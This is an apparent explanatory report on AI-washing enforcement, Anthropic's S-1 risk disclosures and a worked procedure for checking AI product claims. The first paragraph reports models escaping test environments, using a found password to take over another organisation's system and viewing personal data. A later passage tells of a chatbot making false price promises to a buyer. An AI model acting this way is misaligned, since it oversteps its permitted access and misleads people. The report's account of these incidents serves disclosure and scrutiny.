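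Anthropic told investors that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also reported that four models left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026). An outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's data. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had published accounts of four break-ins during cybersecurity tests by early September.

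### Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto and Nate

The SEC began acting against false AI claims with small penalties. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 (SEC, 2024). Each had told potential clients that it would use AI to recommend investments, but neither had developed the promised technology, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024).

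Delphia, which paid the SEC $225,000, falsely claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter" so that it could predict which companies and trends would do well. FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for “AI washing”* reports that the claims appeared in SEC filings, a press release and the company's website. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Clients could hardly have discovered either falsehood from their investment returns, because an adviser's returns can be good or bad whether or not it uses AI.

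The SEC (2025) found that Presto Automation had misled investors in filings and public statements about Presto Voice, its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. This lasted from November 2021 to May 2023, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. For part of that time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had installed, and Presto didn't disclose this. Presto later introduced its own version and claimed it removed the need for people to take orders, although staff had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

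The first fault would hardly matter to a customer ordering a burger, but it mattered to investors. A company that rents its main technology has less to sell than one that owns it, and its supplier can raise the price or stop supplying it. A statement that does customers no harm can therefore mislead investors when it appears in a filing.

Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) lists the provisions under which the SEC charged Presto. One forbids material misstatements in the sale of securities, and the SEC can enforce it even if a company was only careless. Another requires listed companies to have procedures for getting information to the people who decide what to disclose. The SEC was therefore objecting both to Presto's statements and to how the company checked them. Perera's *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*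 (2025) reported that Presto paid nothing. The company had left the Nasdaq stock exchange four months earlier.

On 9 April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, and federal prosecutors in New York criminally charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. Holland & Knight (2025) described these as the first AI-washing cases brought by the SEC and the Justice Department under the new Trump administration. The SEC's campaign, like the FTC's, had continued after the change of government.

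The shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase on any website, and its CEO, Saniger, said it worked "like magic". He raised more than $40 million. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he misled investors about Nate's use of its own AI. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* reports that prosecutors put the app's actual automation rate at "effectively zero". GMA Network quotes their allegation that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

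The prosecutors also allege that Saniger hid the automation rate by calling it a "trade secret". Honest companies give the same reason for withholding test data, so investors can't treat it as a sign of fraud. Nate's investors could have asked the company to let an accountant or engineer see the figure under a confidentiality agreement. Nate was private, so the case also shows that a founder can face prison over an AI claim without selling shares to the public.

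### Anthropic's filing and its public messages

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The announcement is a few sentences long. It gives no price, describes no product, and ends with a notice that it is not an offer to sell shares. Securities rules limit how a company can promote itself while it prepares to list.

A few days later the Anthropic Institute published its warning about AI that improves itself. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Besides the figure for code written by Claude, the institute reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, which investors could find encouraging.

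In the S-1 it published on 26 October, Anthropic presented the same development to investors as a risk factor. It said that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model could therefore undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. The earlier post also included a warning, but the S-1 ties the danger to Anthropic's business.

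The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan finds the warning unsurprising from a company that has long spoken about such risks, and cites chief executive Dario Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The S-1's sentence on existential risk begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", but it doesn't mention that Amodei is among those concerned or give a probability.

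In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to this phrasing. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He is right about the phrasing, but his complaint about playing things down is harder to sustain. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training its next main model for over a month while it improved protection against theft, and warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

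Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The filing's coverage is limited because it is written for investors. Anthropic introduces its risks as events that could harm its reputation, business or finances, so a harm that fell only on other people and never affected the company would not belong in it.

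Anthropic was also more guarded about politics. In October 2025 Jack Clark described the company as "extremely lined up" with the Trump administration in many areas. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later the company warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Between the two statements, in February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court.

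Anthropic listed that dispute among its risks, together with the possible return of export controls and the FTC's demand for information. It did not name Trump, but it told investors that its public positions had already attracted criticism from influential political figures. It also said it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Anthropic's warnings could still be a commercial strategy even though it lists them as a threat to its business, since a company must disclose serious risks whether or not it also expects to benefit.

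The greatest tension is over how fast to develop AI. Amodei had urged all developers to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of Anthropic's business plan. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic wants a slowdown that applies to everyone. Anthropic states in its safety framework that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its own recommendations for the industry. Headlines about an AI company calling for a pause usually leave out that condition.

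### How the threshold statement changed

Anthropic revised its wording on AI-accelerated research twice in 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets the versions side by side, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies what was new on 2 November.

| Version | Whether Anthropic would notice an acceleration | Whether it had met the threshold |
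|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" one until after it has occurred | No warning that the threshold was close |
| 2 November | Adds that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | Keeps the admission | It has met the threshold, and the line about current models is gone |

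The middle column shows a hypothetical risk becoming a disclosed event. An investor who read the October version could have assumed that Anthropic had always noticed such changes in time. The correction took a week and reached investors before they could buy shares.

In the last version, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its safety framework allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace for the threshold to apply. Zinner gives the best argument for counting expectations. Benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for proof would decide on its safeguards too late.

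Expectations are also harder for outsiders to check. METR had studied Anthropic's recent pace, but it could not publish forecasts of how future models would score because of the company's redactions. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But a customer who read only the system card would have seen only the more reassuring statement.

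Two days after the amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had put one of its most important safety statements of the year in a document for prospective investors.

The threat of liability may explain why the statement appeared there first. A company that sold shares while privately believing it had crossed a major safety threshold would risk a lawsuit for not disclosing it. METR's findings, published on 5 November, may also have prompted the statement, as may new evidence inside Anthropic. The three came so close together that outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

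Under its safety framework, Anthropic plans to respond to meeting the threshold by recording critical AI-development work, using AI to look for security threats from people and models inside the company, and reporting on its progress to outside reviewers. In the amendment, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

The admission did not obviously hurt the share sale, though nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share on 17 November. The next day the company set the price at $83, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Some investors may have welcomed the admission, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead of its competitors.

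### What counts as revenue

Financial figures depend on definitions, as safety statements do, though they look firmer. For the first half of 2026, Rijo reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, while Mowshowitz points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable. Mowshowitz attributes the net loss to a rise in Anthropic's value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. A reader who saw only "$80 billion loss" might think that Anthropic had spent the money.

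How a company counts sales through partners can change its reported revenue by billions of dollars. In September 2026, the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the earlier figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

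Suppose customers pay Tarnwick $3 million a month directly and another $2 million through a cloud company, which keeps half. Tarnwick receives $4 million a month, or $48 million a year. If it counts everything its customers paid, it can report $60 million. American accounting rules allow the larger figure if Tarnwick controls the service until the customer receives it, and otherwise only the smaller one. A company can have good reasons for either method, but an investor can't compare the revenue of two companies that use different methods.

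Fortune reported in December, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That is more than a quarter below the earlier $70 billion figure, but most of the apparent fall came from the change in definition. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year at that rate. That quarter includes July and August, when OpenAI was presumably earning less than in September.

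The definition of revenue also affects the comparison with Anthropic, which reported $17.0 billion for the same quarter, 1.7 times OpenAI's $10 billion. If counting partners' sales in full would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40%, as it does its annualized figure, the total would be $14 billion, and Anthropic's revenue would be only about 1.2 times as large. This estimate is rough because the share of sales that goes through partners can change from month to month. Anthropic's figure comes from a document for which it is liable to buyers of its shares, while OpenAI's figures come from press reports, so only Anthropic's investors can look up the definition.

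## A sign-off procedure, worked through on one launch

Many of the AI claims that regulators and journalists later took apart would have failed a careful comparison with their evidence before publication. A company can make that comparison routine by requiring a sign-off, a recorded approval by named people without which a statement may not go out. A thorough review has seven steps:

1. List every claim in the text, express and implied.
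2. Write down what a reader will take each claim to mean.
3. Match each meaning to a test of the same version under the same conditions.
4. State the limits beside the claim.
5. Get approval from someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales, and record any objections.
6. Give sales staff the approved wording.
7. Set an expiry date and plan the correction.

Suppose Tarnwick, which has so far sold only its contract assistant, builds an AI agent that answers customer support tickets. Marketing has drafted a headline for the launch: "Our agent safely resolves 90% of support tickets." The 90% comes from the engineers' test, in which the agent resolved 900 of 1,000 tickets from an online shoe shop.

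### What a buyer would expect

The headline makes two express claims, that the agent resolves 90% of tickets and does so safely. To find the implied claims, Tarnwick can show the headline to a few people who run support teams and ask what they would expect if they bought the agent. Advertisers call this a copy test, and *Dietary Supplements*, an older FTC guide for supplement sellers, describes such tests as valuable evidence of how people read an advertisement.

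| Words in the headline | What a support manager may expect | What Tarnwick can show |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent" | The version on sale today | The engineers tested that version, with the same instructions and help articles |
| "safely" | It won't harm our customers | Reviewers found no harmful answers in 1,000 tickets |
| "resolves" | The customer's problem is gone | Staff read every exchange and checked whether the customer came back within a week |
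| "90%" | We will get about 90% too | 900 of 1,000 tickets, all from one shop |
| "support tickets" | Every ticket we receive | Only the tickets that the shop's rules let the agent answer |

Buyers are likely to care about the number. Parloa, which sells AI for customer service, commissioned a poll of 1,001 American adults, and 85% said they would probably embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, adds that the industry is far from that success rate.

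### Matching the words to the test

The 90% is a fair measurement of what the engineers tested. By the usual formula, 900 successes in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. That range covers only chance variation among the shoe shop's tickets. A bank's customers ask different questions, and no formula can correct for leaving those questions out of the test.

"Support tickets" is a bigger problem because it could mean all tickets or only those the agent received. Before the test, the shop's rules had sent 30% of its tickets, mostly refund disputes and account closures, straight to staff. The agent answered the other 70% and resolved 90% of those, which is 63% of the total. Both figures are correct. The 90% is useful to an engineer comparing two agents, but a manager deciding how many people to employ needs the 63%.

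Real companies face the same choice of denominator. Intercom sells a support agent called Fin, and in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher explains to customers why their figures would change in July 2026. In her example, a business had 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. Intercom used to report a resolution rate of 33% (250 of 750) and would now report 50% (250 of 500). Fin's automation rate, the share of all conversations it resolved, stayed at 25%. Intercom's reason is sensible, since an agent can't resolve a question it never got to answer, and the company let customers switch back to the old figures for about a month. But a manager who noticed only the jump from 33% to 50% would think that Fin had improved.

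"Resolves" needs a definition too. Tarnwick's is strict because its staff read the exchanges. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution, and Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines one as an answer after which the customer confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore usually counts as a success, though Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. Its competitor Zendesk waits for 72 hours of silence and then has an AI system check that the answer was relevant, according to the software company Outlearn, but a relevant answer can still be wrong.

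One Intercom customer checked its own records and posted the result on Intercom's forum under the title *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin was credited with resolving 16 of 40 tickets, but the customer judged that it had not solved 9 of those 16, which would cut its rate from 40% to 17.5%. Forty tickets at one business are too few to show how common the problem is, but the example shows why Tarnwick should read the exchanges before it uses the word "resolves".

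The test doesn't support the word "safely". By the rule of three, 1,000 tickets with no harm still allow a true rate of up to 0.3%. If the agent handled 50,000 tickets a month, that would be as many as 150 harmful cases. The real number could be zero, but Tarnwick can't tell from this test. It would need 30,000 tickets with no harm to bring the upper limit down to five cases a month.

Tarnwick also has to decide what counts as harm before anyone starts tallying cases. A reviewer looking for dangerous advice could easily miss a false promise about a price. *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* ("What to do when AI customer service makes false promises") (Qi, 2026) describes a Chinese buyer who paid a 2,000-yuan deposit on a used car after the seller's chatbot told him the price included the ownership-transfer fee. A salesperson then asked him for another 1,000 yuan to cover the fee. The China Consumers Association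 reports that some businesses refuse to honour such promises, arguing that an AI answer doesn't represent the company.

The shop's rules further weaken the safety result because they kept refund disputes away from the agent, so it never handled the tickets on which a wrong answer would cost a customer most. A business that relaxed those rules to save on staff would be using the agent under conditions Tarnwick had not tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to make tests of customer-facing products resemble real use and to state what they left out.

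### The new wording

Tarnwick's approved headline could be "In a trial at an online shoe shop, our agent resolved 63% of all support tickets." The limits should come directly below it, in readable type: "The shop's rules sent 30% of tickets straight to staff. The agent answered the rest and resolved 90% of them. Results at other businesses will differ."

The word "safely" is gone. Marketing can still say that reviewers found no harmful answers, provided the same sentence gives the size of the trial and the 0.3% limit. If that makes an awkward advertisement, the advertisement can leave safety out and the system card can give the full result. Changing the headline to "up to 90%" would be a poor compromise, because buyers would still expect something near 90% of all tickets.

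### Approval, sales and expiry

Tarnwick's sales director will earn more if the 90% stays, so somebody else, perhaps the head of testing, should decide whether to keep it. That person's bonus should not depend on revenue or on meeting the launch date. In a young company nearly everyone owns shares, so hardly anyone is completely disinterested. A lawyer should also read the draft, but would probably miss the 30% because the draft doesn't mention it.

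The record should contain the exact wording, the places where staff may use it, the version tested, the approver's name, and every objection with its reply. A marketer might object that competitors advertise 90% and that 63% will look worse. In reply, the approver could allow the two figures to appear together, as they do in the new text. An engineer might object that questions about shoes are easier than most, and the approver could then require that "online shoe shop" stay in the headline.

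The FTC's final *Decision and Order* against Workado, the company with the AI-text detector, is a useful guide to what else belongs in the file. It requires Workado to keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suits customers' expected uses, and a record of how it kept training data out of the test. Workado must also have adequate evidence each time it repeats a claim. The order applies only to Workado, but Tarnwick would be wise not to rely on an old approval for a new brochure.

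Sales staff need the approved sentence and answers to likely customer questions. If a bank asks whether it will get 63%, the answer is that Tarnwick doesn't know but can run a trial on the bank's own tickets. Staff also need to know which phrases to avoid, starting with "90% of tickets". Fleischaker recommends checking earnings-call scripts as well as sales slides, since an executive may repeat the old headline to investors.

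The approval should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and immediately if Tarnwick changes the model, its instructions or the definition of "resolved". Outside events can also end it. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back. If more customers then ask for a person, the agent will resolve fewer tickets, and Tarnwick will need a new figure. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) suggests that advertisers set up a process to track new research, rules and challenges from competitors that affect their evidence.

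Suppose a retest in March gives 55%. Tarnwick should already have decided who will change the website and who will write to everybody who received the old slide. It can reach those people only if it kept a list of them. The message should give both figures, because a customer who reads only that Tarnwick has "updated its performance data" won't know the number fell. The email the FTC wrote for Workado to send is a good model. It repeats the 98% claim and adds, "We've stopped making those claims."

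### What the drug industry does

Troutman advises companies to treat AI claims as rigorously as claims that a drug works. American drug companies have a committee review their promotional material before using it. Dankiewicz's *Time to Review Your Promotional Review?* describes the committee's three core members. A medical reviewer, usually with an advanced degree, checks each claim against the data and the label approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A lawyer checks the material against the law and industry codes, and a regulatory specialist checks it against the FDA's advertising rules.

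Most committees also have a proofreader, who can confirm that the final version includes every change the reviewers asked for. A proofreader might have noticed that the bars in OpenAI's GPT-5 charts didn't match their labels. Dankiewicz also recommends a "core claims document", which tracks each claim and its evidence so that staff don't have to work from memory.

Britain relies more on one named person. PMCPA's *Clause 8*, part of the code that governs how companies promote prescription medicines there, requires a registered doctor or pharmacist (or, for dental products, a dentist) to certify the final form of each item as "a fair and truthful presentation of the facts about the medicine". The certifier can't be the person responsible for writing the material, and the company must give regulators the names of its certifiers in advance. It must also record whom it sent the material to and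 when it first did so. Tarnwick would need the same kind of list to send a correction.

An AI company could copy most of this quickly. The difficulty is that a model, unlike a drug, may change every few weeks. The British code requires companies to recertify material at least every two years, and Tarnwick might replace its agent a dozen times in that time.

An AI company's reviewers also have less to check a claim against than drug reviewers, who can compare an advertisement with a label the FDA has approved. Tarnwick writes its own system card, so its approver has to judge the test behind a claim, and testers don't yet agree on how to do that. In 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge".

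The drug industry's reviewers also work under a regulator that sees what they approve. Companies generally have to send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, according to *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a textbook from the professional society RAPS, and the FDA can respond with a warning letter. AI companies don't routinely send their advertisements to anyone. Drug companies can also ask the FDA to comment on launch material beforehand. The FDA aims to comment within 45 days, according to RAPS, and did so for between half and all of the core launch material in 2017 and 2018. A developer that releases a model every month would have replaced the model before the comments arrived.

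Even this system has failed repeatedly. The PMCPA lists 12 recent entries under its main certification rule, and nine include a breach of it. Those cases came from complaints or company admissions, so they don't show how often companies break the rule, but they do show that companies don't always follow a strict written procedure.

### Running the steps from outside

A journalist or buyer can apply some of the same steps to a claim a company has already published. Anthropic's case study *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* is a good one to try, because Intercom's Fin runs on Claude and both companies gain if readers are impressed.

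The express claim is that Fin resolves "up to 86%" of a customer's support volume. A reader could easily take that to mean that a typical business gets close to 86%, and that the figure covers every request. Anthropic also gives an average of 51%, which corrects the first reading. The law firm Kelley Drye advises in *Advertising and Marketing Standards* that a typical customer should be able to expect the advertised result under normal conditions, so 51% would have been a safer headline.

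"Support volume" is harder to check because only Intercom and its customers know what share of conversations Fin takes part in. Intercom normally calculates its resolution rate from the conversations Fin takes part in, not from all of them. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent automation rate* gives an example in which Fin takes part in half of a business's conversations and resolves 60% of those, or 30% of the total. If Fin took part in half the conversations at an average business in Anthropic's case study, a 51% resolution rate would mean it resolved about 26% of the total. If it took part in all of them, "51% of support volume" would be right.

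| Step | What an outsider can do | What only the company can supply |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims and their likely meanings | All of it, from the published text | Nothing |
| Match each claim to a test | Look for the version, the sample size and the definitions | The test data, the settings and any unpublished runs |
| Check the limits | Compare the headline with the footnotes and help pages | The cases it left out |
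| Check the approval | Nothing | The approver's name, pay and record of objections |
| Check the sales wording | Compare a sales deck with the website, if a customer shares one | Scripts and coaching notes |
| Check the expiry date | Look for product changes since the claim | Whether it ran the test again |

Buyers can find out more than journalists because they can ask questions before they sign. Intercom's guide *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* tells them to ask every vendor how many "resolved" conversations the same customer reopens within 24 or 48 hours. Buyers can also run a trial and read a random sample of the conversations.

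People without access to the data sometimes have other evidence. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union disputed this because its members saw calls increasing, staff working overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union says the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as the Cootamundra Herald reported. The admission was about how many staff the bank needed, so the bot may still have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for other reasons. Nobody outside the bank can tell without the call records.

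The FTC could have made such checks easier in the Workado case, but it dropped the proposed requirement to describe the evidence online. The final order refers to a provision on public statements that it does not contain. The FTC also refused two advocacy groups' request for independent testing of the detector, saying it was enough to require Workado to hold adequate evidence. A customer who doubts Workado's next accuracy figure will therefore have to trust the company or rely on the FTC to check its evidence.

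### What the review costs

Most of the delay comes from testing. Reading 1,000 exchanges at five minutes each takes 83 hours, about two weeks of one person's time, and Tarnwick would have to repeat the work for each new version. Software could grade the exchanges faster. The government network's guidance recommends checking automatic grades against people's judgements on a representative sample, so staff might read 100 exchanges instead of 1,000. A launch would still take a few days longer than it would for a competitor with looser standards.

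Reviewers may also make the text bland. Replacing "63% of all support tickets" with "helps support teams do more" is quicker than checking the number, but it removes the only useful fact in the advertisement. Tarnwick could require any reviewer who deletes a figure to propose another one or explain in the record why none is possible. That won't help if buyers prefer the rival that advertises 90%, although Tarnwick could challenge the rival's claim before the NAD, the advertising industry's own reviewer.

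A review can also hide bad news. *Promotional Review Best Practices*, by the law firm Manatt, describes the shared aim of a drug company's reviewers as "optimizing commercial success while keeping the company safe". A committee with that aim has a reason to remove false claims, which are dangerous to the company, but little reason to add unwelcome facts. If Tarnwick's reviewers had found three harmful answers in the 1,000 tickets, they would still have deleted "safely", the published headline would have been the same, and customers would not have learned about the harmful answers.

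Recording objections makes this harder to do quietly, but it also creates documents that a regulator or a customer's lawyer could demand. Tarnwick's lawyers may therefore advise staff to raise doubts by phone. A company that accepts the risk can also list every test before running it and give the approver the full list with the draft. The approver would then see, for example, that the engineers had also tried the agent at a bank, and could ask why the headline covers only the shoe shop.
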